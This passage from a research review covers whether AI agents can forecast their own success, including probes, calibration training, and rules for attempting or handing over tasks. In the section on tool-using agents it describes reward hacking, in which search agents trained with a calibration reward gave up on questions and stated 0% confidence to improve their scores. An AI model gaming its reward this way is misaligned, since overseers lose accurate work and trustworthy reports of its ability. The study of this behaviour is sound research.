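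This is reasonable evidence that some private information exists, but it overstates how useful that information is. Nobody knows in advance which questions two models will disagree on. On those questions, the target fails whenever the outsider succeeds, so an outside probe scores worse if it has picked up signs of the outsider's own success.

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, also used different models' activations to predict the same results. In several cases, a model's own activations predicted its correctness less well than another model's did. The activations of Qwen3.5-122B worked best for all 11 models in one set, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91. Many of these models were closed, so outsiders can't read their activations. The questions came from ten benchmarks, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks probably account for part of these scores.

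### A small model that forecasts for larger ones

In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) used a much smaller model as the outside observer. This "scout" is a frozen model with 4 billion parameters that processes each question without generating text. For each of five candidate models, they fitted two linear probes to the scout's activations, one to predict whether the candidate would answer correctly and the other to predict how many tokens it would generate. The candidates were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models that differed in size and reasoning effort. The questions came from nine datasets covering programming, maths, general knowledge and reasoning, most with a few hundred training problems.

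When the scout model's activations were used to predict whether the candidate models would succeed, the average AUROC across candidates ranged from 0.57 on SuperGPQA, a set of specialist knowledge questions, to 0.84 on APPS, a set of programming problems. Predictions from a text-embedding model of the same size scored lower on every dataset, between 0.54 and 0.76. The scout's activations therefore contain information about difficulty that the embeddings lack, even though the scout is not one of the candidates.

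Output length was predictable for a similar reason. The same problems produced long answers from most candidates, and a candidate's repeated answers to the same problem tended to be similar in length. The probes explained 71 to 75% of the variation in the logarithm of length on LiveCodeBench, but only 26 to 62% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Milios and Pal then used the forecasts to choose a candidate for each question, weighing its chance of success against its cost. They compared this router with one that assumed each candidate always writes its median number of tokens. Both routers used the same success forecasts, so the difference in spending measures the value of forecasting cost. At equal accuracy, the scout's length forecasts cut spending by 9 to 33% on eight of the nine datasets. Knowing the true lengths would have saved 29 to 61% on those eight. On the ninth, BigCodeBench,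 the forecasts saved almost nothing because solutions there are short and similar in length.

The scout takes only 19 to 28 milliseconds per question on one high-end graphics processor. Scouts with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gave similar savings. On five datasets, length probes fitted to only 20 problems kept 51 to 81% of the full saving.

Its success forecasts have clearer limits:

- **New datasets.** The AUROC on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.83 to 0.67 when the success probes had trained only on other programming datasets.
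- **Highest accuracy.** On seven datasets, the router's most accurate setting was still 0.2 to 2.7 points less accurate than the best single candidate. The scout couldn't reliably identify the questions on which a generally weaker model would do better.
- **Choice of candidates.** Most of the saving disappeared without a cheap candidate that could solve a good share of the problems. The main experiments also cover only two model families.

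A further test used 1,432 software repair tasks from the SWE-smith collection, with each candidate writing one patch per task. Between 25% and 37% of the patches passed, and the scout predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83. Kaddour and colleagues collected agents' own forecasts on SWE-bench Pro, and these had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64. However, the scout's probes were trained on labelled results from similar tasks, while the agents had no such training. SWE-smith also contains many tasks from each repository, so the probes' accuracy may partly reflect familiarity with the repositories.

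Milios and Pal's results show that an outside observer can make useful forecasts. They did not fit probes to the candidates' own activations, so their results do not show whether an outside observer forecasts as well as the model itself.

### Models anticipating their own answers

Most recent experiments on self-prediction also find little or no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how a model's answers would change if the prompt changed. Each learned from data about itself and from data about the other, and each predicted the other's changes as well as the other did. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), models tried to predict which considerations would decide their forecasts of future events. They were at most slightly better at this for their own forecasts than for another model's.

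Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in other tests. The models' predictions correlated at 0.19 with the actual results. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the models' behaviour from the same records, reached 0.28, so the useful information was evidently in the records.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result for explanations. A model's explanation of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than one from a model in another family did, even when that model was stronger. Part of this advantage may come from access to the model's own reasoning, which doesn't exist before an attempt.

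*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* uses a game to test whether a model can anticipate its own answers, judging by the choices it makes. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but not which answer it gave. To be sure of changing its answer, it has to work out what it chose the first time. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than when told only that their response had been lost. But most of them may have used another strategy, such as choosing more randomly.

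### What long tasks add

Much of an agent's success depends on its scaffold, its tools and the hidden tests, which are all outside the model. The model's information about these comes only from its training and what it can read, and an outside observer can read the same material. The observer may even know more, because a company that uses the agent has a log of its successes and failures, while most of the model's training text was written before the model existed.

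Imagining the work in advance may not help much either. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. It concludes that these simulations restate what the model already believes about an action and add no knowledge of the environment. Only the part of a simulation about whether the action could be carried out predicted a correct choice. Imagining a whole run of 50 steps would presumably be harder.

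An agent could still have some advantage over an outside observer, because agents with similar overall success rates can solve different tasks, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did on security repairs. If some of these differences depend on what each model learned in training about a library or a type of flaw, the small advantage on factual questions might carry over to coding. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, which requires both memory and reasoning.

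No one seems to have published a fair test of forecasts made before a long task. Kaddour and colleagues swapped models, but only to review finished patches.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A suitable experiment would combine methods that researchers have already used separately:

1. **Collect repeated results.** Run several open models of similar ability in one scaffold, at least five times per task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) shows that this is feasible on a large scale. It ran 21 models five times each on 1,320 tasks from three benchmarks, which gave 138,600 runs.
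2. **Ask every model about every model.** Before any run, give each forecaster the same task, code, description of the scaffold and record of the target's results on other repositories. Each model then forecasts its own success and that of the others.
3. **Add trained predictors.** Fit probes to each model's activations and to those of a small scout, using the same results for all of them. Test them only on repositories absent from the training data, so that recognising a repository can't help.
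4. **Compute the self-advantage for each pair of models.** Do this for all tasks, and separately for tasks on which the two models' success rates differ.
5. **Change the agent.** Fine-tune one model so that its abilities change, without giving any forecaster new results. A model with privileged access should adjust its forecasts to its new abilities, while an outsider with the old record can't.

The experiment needs many tasks. If half the attempts succeed and the AUROC is near 0.75, its standard error is about 0.05 on 100 tasks and 0.013 on 1,320. An advantage of 0.02, like the one on the factual questions, would be undetectable on 100 tasks and could be missed on 1,320 with only one pair of models. An advantage of 0.05 should be detectable on 1,320 tasks. Most users would only need to rule out an advantage of 0.05, because a smaller one would rarely justify consulting the agent when a scout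 can forecast in milliseconds.

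## Whether training can make forecasts reliable

Even an agent with no private information about itself could forecast well if it made good use of what it can read. Whether training can teach it to do so depends on why its forecasts are poor. The problem may mainly be that the model states probabilities that are too high, even though it can tell easy tasks from hard ones. Training it to state lower probabilities would fix this. But if the model lacks the information that separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, only better information would improve how it ranks tasks by their chance of success.

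### Correcting the numbers

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its forecasts afterwards. Platt scaling does this with two constants, a and b:

corrected forecast = σ(a × logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit turns a probability into a number that can take any value, positive or negative, and the sigmoid σ turns that number back into a probability. A program chooses the values of a and b that best fit past forecasts and outcomes.

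Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks. It forecasts a 90% chance of success on 100 of them and completes 40, and it forecasts 70% on the other 100 and completes 20. The best fit is a = 0.73 and b = −2.0, which turns 90% into 40% and 70% into 20%. A new forecast of 80% would become 27%.

| | Stated forecasts | After Platt scaling | Constant 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | +50 points | 0 | 0 |
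| ECE | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The correction removes all the overconfidence, but the corrected forecasts are barely better than forecasting 30% for every task. Scaling with a positive a keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.62.

*Pinocchio* (2026) reports that about 100 labelled examples were enough to cut the calibration error of language models' confidence estimates from 0.271 to 0.050. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models, three of them trained for the task. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the untrained models and by at most 0.007 for the trained ones, and no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. Platt scaling fits only two constants, yet it removed most of the trained models' advantage in Brier score.

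Temperature scaling, a simpler method, leaves out b, so it can't move a forecast from above 50% to below it. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling reduced one small model's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. A larger model in the same experiments answered 89% of questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509, which no rescaling could improve.

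Platt scaling also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that rescaling fitted to one set of questions fails when the model's accuracy differs on the next set. Suppose an upgrade raises the success rate in the example from 30% to 80%, but the agent still gives the higher forecast to the same share of its successes and the same share of its failures. It would then complete 86% of the tasks it rates at 90%, and 70% of those it rates at 70%. Its original forecasts would be nearly right, and the corrected ones would be about 48 points too low.

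### Rewarding the true probability

Training can go further than rescaling because it changes the model that makes the forecast. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned higher rewards. Forecasts should therefore be rewarded with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward when the model states the true probability.

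The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It is one minus the Brier score of a single forecast, so it has this property too. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

This is highest when c = p.

A reward of 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the forecast and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, can train a model to overstate its chance of success, even though it looks reasonable. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p + (2p − 1)c, which rises with c whenever p is above one half. A model with a 60% chance of success would therefore maximize its expected reward by claiming 100%.

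### Confidence in a single answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = Y − (c − Y)²

With the Brier term, a model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance p of being right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated but would earn no reward. If the training program instead used the logarithmic score, another proper rule, a certain failure would earn more than an attempt with an accurately stated chance of success below about 65%.

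Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
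| Untrained | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved the ranking of answers as well as the calibration, but lowered accuracy by about one point. Rescaling could not have improved the ranking, so the untrained model's problem was not only that its stated numbers were too high. Some of the gain may come from noticing that a paragraph is missing, which is easier for a model than judging its own reasoning. On maths problems, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Telling a model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The bug-finding prompt for coding agents also relied on instructions alone.

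Some overconfidence seems to come from earlier training. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a form of distillation in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has extra help, such as a worked solution. The copy is nearly always certain because it has seen the solution, and the model learns to imitate that certainty even though it hasn't. After such training on tool-use problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 99.6% confident on average but right 67.6% of the time.

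Zhang and colleagues then replaced the copy's confidence with the model's own success rate over several attempts. Mean confidence fell to 69.9%, close to the model's accuracy of 70.6%. Training had corrected the average, but the calibration error was still 0.228 because some forecasts were too high and others too low.

### Confidence before the answer

A model trained with RLCR states its confidence after working out an answer, so it is reviewing that answer rather than forecasting. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to state their confidence first. Their method, CoCA, samples several attempts at each question and rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the share that succeed. If three of eight attempts are right, the target is 37.5%. CoCA applies this reward only to the words that state the confidence, so that the model can't improve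 its calibration by changing its answers. Training on maths alone reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

A model can have low calibration error even if its forecasts barely distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a simplified version of CoCA. On maths problems, its calibration error was 0.023, but its AUROC was only 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The model solved 83% of the problems and evidently gave nearly all of them the same forecast. A 7-billion-parameter model had a higher AUROC of 0.681.

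Finlay and colleagues describe how training can get stuck in this way. The training program compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question, which all share one target. If the forecasts hardly differ, their rewards hardly differ either, and the much larger differences in the reward for correct answers outweigh them. Their method trains the forecast alone for the first 100 to 400 steps, which kept the forecasts varied. The simplified CoCA left out the original's separate treatment of forecast and answer, so its collapse isn't direct evidence against the original.

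### Agents that use tools

Training can also go wrong when the agent finds an easier way to make its self-assessments accurate. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first compared how two tools affect a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mean confidence on questions it got wrong. On HotpotQA questions, this rose from 86% without tools to 97% for an agent trained to search. On a set of school competition problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 87% for an agent trained to run code.

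One proposed explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, which the agent takes as support, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but the tool may not be the only cause, because the two groups of questions also differ in subject and the agents were trained differently.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with several rewards. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

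| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with one third of the Brier term | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR produced by far the best confidence scores but halved accuracy, which Xuan and colleagues call reward hacking. An agent can make its failure easy to predict by giving up on a question and stating 0% confidence, which raises the AUROC without improving its judgement of difficulty. Trying still has a higher expected reward, p² for a chance of success p, but the incentive is weak on hard questions, where a 10% chance of success gives an expected reward of just 0.01.

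The margin-separated reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

correct answer: 1 + β × [1 − (1 − c)²]
wrong answer: −β × c²

The weight β can differ in each line. If the weights are equal, stating the true probability p still maximizes the expected reward, which becomes p + βp². A 10% chance of success then gives an expected reward of at least 0.1. This reward preserved the agent's accuracy and produced a modest but real improvement in ranking.

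The improvement partly carried over to other factual questions, where the calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192 and the AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. For an agent that solves maths problems with code, the calibration error stayed above 0.5 on the hardest problems. These agents rated finished answers, which is easier than forecasting success before an attempt.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

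Hathidara comes closest to training a success forecast for multi-step tasks. A Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters had up to 30 steps per attempt in ALFWorld, the simulated household. At every step it chose an action and then stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Training used groups of six attempts at the same task. After each attempt, the training program used the Brier reward to score the probability stated at each step against the final outcome.

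Hathidara trained four versions of the agent, which differ in how they weight successes and how they keep the forecasts spread out. A control agent got a reward for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for accuracy. Hathidara tested them all on the same 128 new tasks.

| Measure | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
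| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| AUROC, all steps | 0.740 | 0.754 | 0.742–0.799 |
| AUROC of the step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.827–0.845 |

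The agents' success rate stayed at about 20%, so better confidence did not come from giving up.

**Much of the calibration gain comes from matching the base rate.** The base rate of success over all steps is only 5.7%, because failed attempts run longer than successful ones. The untrained agent's mean confidence was 48%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores were at most 0.01 better than that of a constant 5.7% forecast. In the first three steps, where the base rate is 20%, a constant forecast at that rate would score about 0.16, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157. Hathidara also attributes much of the improvement to the base rate.

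Some of the remaining calibration error comes from the reward. One version adds 0.4 × c(1 − c) to the Brier reward, where c is the agent's forecast, to keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%. If the true chance of success is p, the forecast with the highest expected reward is then (p + 0.2) / 1.4 instead of p. This is 14% even for a task with no chance of success. At the actual success rate of 5.7%, the formula gives a mean forecast of 18%, and the agent's mean forecast was 16%.

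**The step number alone predicts success well when forecasts are scored over whole attempts.** Suppose every successful attempt takes 10 steps and every failed one takes 30. A rule that uses only the step number, giving earlier steps higher forecasts, has an AUROC of 0.83, because two thirds of the steps in failed attempts come after step 10, when the successful attempts have ended. In ALFWorld, the same rule did better than any of the trained agents over all steps. It was at chance within the first three steps, so those steps are a fairer test of foresight.

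After training, the agent's first-step forecasts distinguished between tasks to some extent, but not between attempts at the same task, where AUROC stayed at chance. First-step AUROC matters most for deciding whether to attempt a task, because at that point the agent has chosen an action but has not yet seen its effect. In a separate check, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks when it always used its most probable output.

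The results for the first three steps divide in the same way. Within-task AUROC did not improve in any of the paired comparisons with the untrained agent, although each comparison included only 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures. The between-task gain was small, and it was statistically significant for only one version.

Training therefore seems to have made an existing judgement available earlier. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well by its average confidence over three steps. If it had continued only with the half of tasks with the highest average confidence, it would have succeeded 36% of the time, and no trained version did better. The trained agents gained some of this ranking ability at the first step.

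Hathidara's tests on recorded runs also suggest that the untrained model's outputs contained information about its chances of success that its stated confidence did not reflect. In ALFWorld, the uncertainty in its choice of tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.517 for its stated confidence. Most of this predictive power remained after controlling for step number and output length. This favours the view that the problem lies in how the agent expresses confidence, at least for easy-to-read signs of trouble in short household tasks.

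**TextWorld is only a partial exception.** In this second environment, a set of text adventure games, training raised within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three. That would mean the agent could foresee how a single attempt would go, perhaps from the action it had just chosen. But the effect disappeared over whole attempts, and the average over the first three steps rose only from 0.476 to 0.506. The control agent reached 0.517 without any reward for accurate confidence. Hathidara therefore does not attribute the gain to the calibration reward.

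Each version was trained only once, on 45 tasks, so another run could give different figures. A 14-billion-parameter agent's pooled AUROC rose by 0.032, which is within the margin of error. The agent succeeded too rarely in live WebShop tests for its forecasts to be assessed. Hathidara did not compare the trained agents with an untrained agent after Platt scaling, which would have shown how much of the reduction in Brier score required training.

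### New kinds of task

Calibration learned in training usually carries over in part to new tasks, but Damani and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar question sets, seven times the error on HotpotQA. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained with RLCR are severely overconfident on unfamiliar tasks and bunch their forecasts at a few extreme values. It finds that a preparatory round of training reduces both problems. Errors are largest where a model's success rate differs most from its rate in training. Finlay and colleagues' models solved most of the maths problems they trained on but only 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, which cover obscure facts. Their best-calibrated 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.028 on the maths and 0.296 on SimpleQA.

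Training on a broader mix of tasks may make forecasts more reliable. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate predictor on seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, the set of general assistant tasks. The predictor's calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best predictor trained on GAIA. But it assesses a run after the agent has finished, and a forecaster that sees only the instructions would have less information.

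### Agents that improve after training

A forecaster trained on one version of an agent may still reflect that version's abilities after a better one replaces it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* by training confidence estimators on copies of open models saved at earlier stages of training and applying them to copies saved later.

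An outdated estimator can still look accurate, because the copies mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Wang and colleagues therefore also scored the estimators only on questions where one copy succeeds and another fails, much as Ashuach and colleagues did with different models. An estimator based only on a question's difficulty would give both copies the same confidence and do no better than chance. On these questions, the methods they tested did worse than estimators trained on the later copies. This was true even of a method that needs no training and uses the probability a model assigns to its own answer. For one model, this method's AUROC on all questions was 0.886, almost equal to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the later copies. On the questions where the copies differed, its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.825 for the trained estimator.

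Training on several copies at once helped, perhaps because it favours signs of knowledge that hold across versions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of a separate confidence model that learns alongside the main one. The confidence model transferred reliably between training stages, but less consistently to models whose internal representations had changed more.

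Further training can also undo calibration. Zhang and colleagues taught a model tool use and then chemistry. Its calibration error on chemistry was 0.513 with ordinary distillation and 0.126 when they used their corrected confidence targets in both stages. A developer would probably have to keep training the agent to forecast for as long as it keeps learning.

These questions matter most for frontier agents on long software tasks, where nobody appears to have tried this kind of training. The largest models in these training experiments have about 30 billion parameters, and Hathidara's agents stopped after 30 short steps. Collecting outcomes need not be prohibitively expensive. Hathidara's main training runs used 2,880 attempts each, which would cost between $2,000 and $2,900 at the average price of a SWE-bench Verified attempt, not counting the training itself. Tasks that take an agent many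 hours would cost far more. Developers who use reinforcement learning on coding tasks already collect the outcomes, so they would only have to ask the agent for a forecast before each attempt.

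## When to attempt, hand over or stop: how good a forecast must be

Researchers also disagree about whether current forecasts are good enough to act on. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi and colleagues used forecasts to match their best model's accuracy on maths problems at up to 70% lower cost. Barkan and colleagues found that models made poor decisions about paid work because they overestimated their chances of success. Both results can be right, because how accurate a forecast must be depends on what success, failure and the alternatives are worth.

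### A rule for attempting a task

Let V be the value of a success, L the loss from a failure that nobody notices, c the cost of trying, and h the net value of handing the task to a person or a stronger model. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth on average:

pV − (1 − p)L − c

The agent should attempt the task when this is more than h, which means:

p > (h + L + c) / (V + L)

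With V = 100, L = 50, c = 5 and h = 40, the threshold is 95/150, or 0.63. If nobody else could do the task, h would be 0 and the threshold would fall to 0.37.

Suppose an agent forecasts a 73% chance of success on every task but succeeds on 35%, roughly like GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-bench Pro. It attempts every task, because 73% is above the threshold, and averages 35 − 32.5 − 5 = −2.5 per task. Handing over every task would have earned 40 per task.

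The loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Attempting a task with a 60% chance of success loses only 5 points compared with handing it over, while attempting one with a 35% chance loses 42.5. Forecasts therefore most need to put a task on the correct side of the threshold, and errors often do no harm when the true probability is far from it.

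### What better ranking adds

Recalibration would change the agent's forecast from 73% to 35% on every task. The agent would then hand over every task and earn 40 points per task, a gain of 42.5, without being any better at telling which tasks it would succeed on. The table shows what better ranking could add. In every row, the agent would succeed on 35% of the tasks if it attempted them all, and all the forecasts except the first are calibrated.

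| Forecasts | AUROC | Tasks attempted | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% on every task | 0.50 | 100% | −2.5 |
| 35% on every task | 0.50 | 0% | 40 |
| 50% on a quarter of tasks, 30% on the rest | 0.58 | 0% | 40 |
| 80% on a quarter of tasks, 20% on the rest | 0.75 | 25% | 46.25 |
| Perfect foresight | 1.00 | 35% | 59.25 |

The forecasts with an AUROC of 0.58 contain some information, but they don't help here because even the better group of tasks is below the threshold. The agents' own forecasts on SWE-bench Pro ranked tasks about as well, so they could easily have the same problem. If handing over were worth only 10, the threshold would be 0.43. An agent using the same forecasts would then attempt the better quarter of the tasks and average 12.5, compared with 10 for handing over everything.

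So no single AUROC is good enough for every purpose. The forecast also has to add more points than making it uses up. In this example the better forecaster adds 6.25 points per task, so exploring the code before each decision would not be worthwhile if it used up 10 points.

### Trying first and checking afterwards

An agent can also try every task, check the result and hand over only the failures. If the check is free and never wrong, this is worth:

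pV + (1 − p)h − c

In the example, this gives 35 + 26 − 5 = 56, compared with 46.25 from the forecaster with an AUROC of 0.75. The remaining gap of 3.25 to perfect foresight is the cost of the failed attempts. An attempt is now worthwhile whenever p exceeds c/(V − h), or 8%. A user hardly needs a forecast when the check is reliable and attempts are cheap.

Checks are often unreliable, however. At a threshold of 90%, the search agents' final confidence caught about 76% of failures and wrongly rejected about 16% of successes. A check this accurate would lower the average in this example to 38.5, slightly worse than handing over every task.

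If each attempt costs 30 instead of 5, attempting every task with a perfect check gives an average of 31, and an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. The forecaster with an AUROC of 0.75 could pick out the most promising quarter of the tasks, and attempting only those and checking the results would raise the average to 44.5. Forecasting before the start is therefore most valuable for long, costly tasks and for work whose failures are hard to detect.

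*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same choice for a worker who may delegate a task to an AI system, check the result and redo the task if the check finds an error. If the check finds every error, delegating is cheaper when:

p > (cost of AI + cost of checking) / cost of doing the task oneself

If a task would take $100 of the worker's time, the AI costs $5 and checking costs $20, the threshold is 25%. In this model, errors the worker misses add nothing to the worker's own costs, so a careless check can look cheaper than it is. The loss L in the decision rule accounts for these errors.

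### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The decision rule is a version of one that C. K. Chow developed for character recognition in papers from 1957 and 1970. Researchers call it rejection when a recognition system declines to classify an unclear character. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know whether that likelihood is 88% or 96%, because it should answer either way.

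The rule for agents takes Chow's form when written in terms of the chance of failure:

1 − p < (V − c − h) / (V + L)

The numerator is what the user loses by handing over a task that the agent would have completed, and the denominator is the difference between a success and an unnoticed failure. In the example, the fraction is 55/150, so the loss from handing over such a task is 0.37 times the loss from an error.

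Chow assumed the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and coauthors showed that Chow's rule performs badly when estimates of them are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A company could set separate thresholds for different kinds of task if its agent is more overconfident about some than others.

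Chow's rule also gives every rejection the same cost, regardless of who deals with the rejected case. Learning to defer drops this assumption by modelling the expert's mistakes as well. In the method from Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a classifier has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". Training minimises:

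loss = −log s(correct answer) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer)

Here s is the share of probability that the classifier gives to an output. The classifier defers when the share for deferring is at least as high as the share for every answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) explains that the second term rewards deferring only on examples that the expert gets right. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) notes that the expert probably has knowledge that the classifier lacks, so the expert can beat even the best possible classifier.

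For agents, this means that h should vary from task to task. Suppose the expert succeeds with probability q and costs e. Then h = qV − (1 − q)L − e, and the agent should attempt the task itself rather than hand it over when:

p > q − (e − c) / (V + L)

If an expert costs 35 and succeeds 83% of the time, h is still 40 and the threshold is still 0.63. If the expert's chance of success on a particular task is only 60%, the threshold falls to 0.40. When the agent's and the expert's chances are both low enough, dropping the task is better than attempting it or handing it over.

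Agents tend to fail on the same tasks, so a stronger model is likely to be least reliable on the tasks a weaker agent most needs to hand over. A company that assumes a fixed h will therefore overestimate the benefit of handing over its hardest work.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested this kind of decision directly by offering models paid work. In each of 512 trials, a model was offered nine contracts, one at a time, each for a short Python function. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining paid nothing. A model would therefore maximise its average profit by accepting only contracts on which its chance of success was above 50%. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It had access to its earlier decisions, submitted code and outcomes.

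The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. A model would earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or declined every contract, and 50 cents per contract if it predicted its success perfectly.

Each model nearly always accepted a contract when its stated probability of success was above some threshold, and declined it otherwise. These thresholds showed that all the models were somewhat averse to risk. But their forecasts still averaged above 50% after repeated failures, so they made worse decisions than they would have with more accurate forecasts.

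Some models earned more with experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

The successful models gained mainly by accepting fewer contracts, rather than by getting better at judging which ones they could complete. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so these models must already have had some ability to judge this. A model that accepts nearly every contract doesn't use that ability. If it accepts 70% of the contracts it can complete and 40% of the others, it earns 15 cents per contract.

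The experiment is only indirect evidence about long tasks. The functions were short, and the models had to decide without hidden reasoning. The main data set included only tasks that either all the models solved or all of them failed, which probably made the good contracts easier to recognise. Better self-forecasts could also help a misused system avoid serious failures.

### Who should apply the threshold

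Models may use consistent thresholds that are not the right ones. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then to act on the prediction or escalate it to a person. Each prompt included a rule of thumb and its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the answers to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

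These implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, whose fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones, so a company would have to measure each model's threshold before deployment.

Telling a model how much worse an error was than escalating did not always lead it to the right choice. When an error was four times as bad as escalating, the model should have escalated if its chance of success was below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice.

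| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy, with more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy and costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

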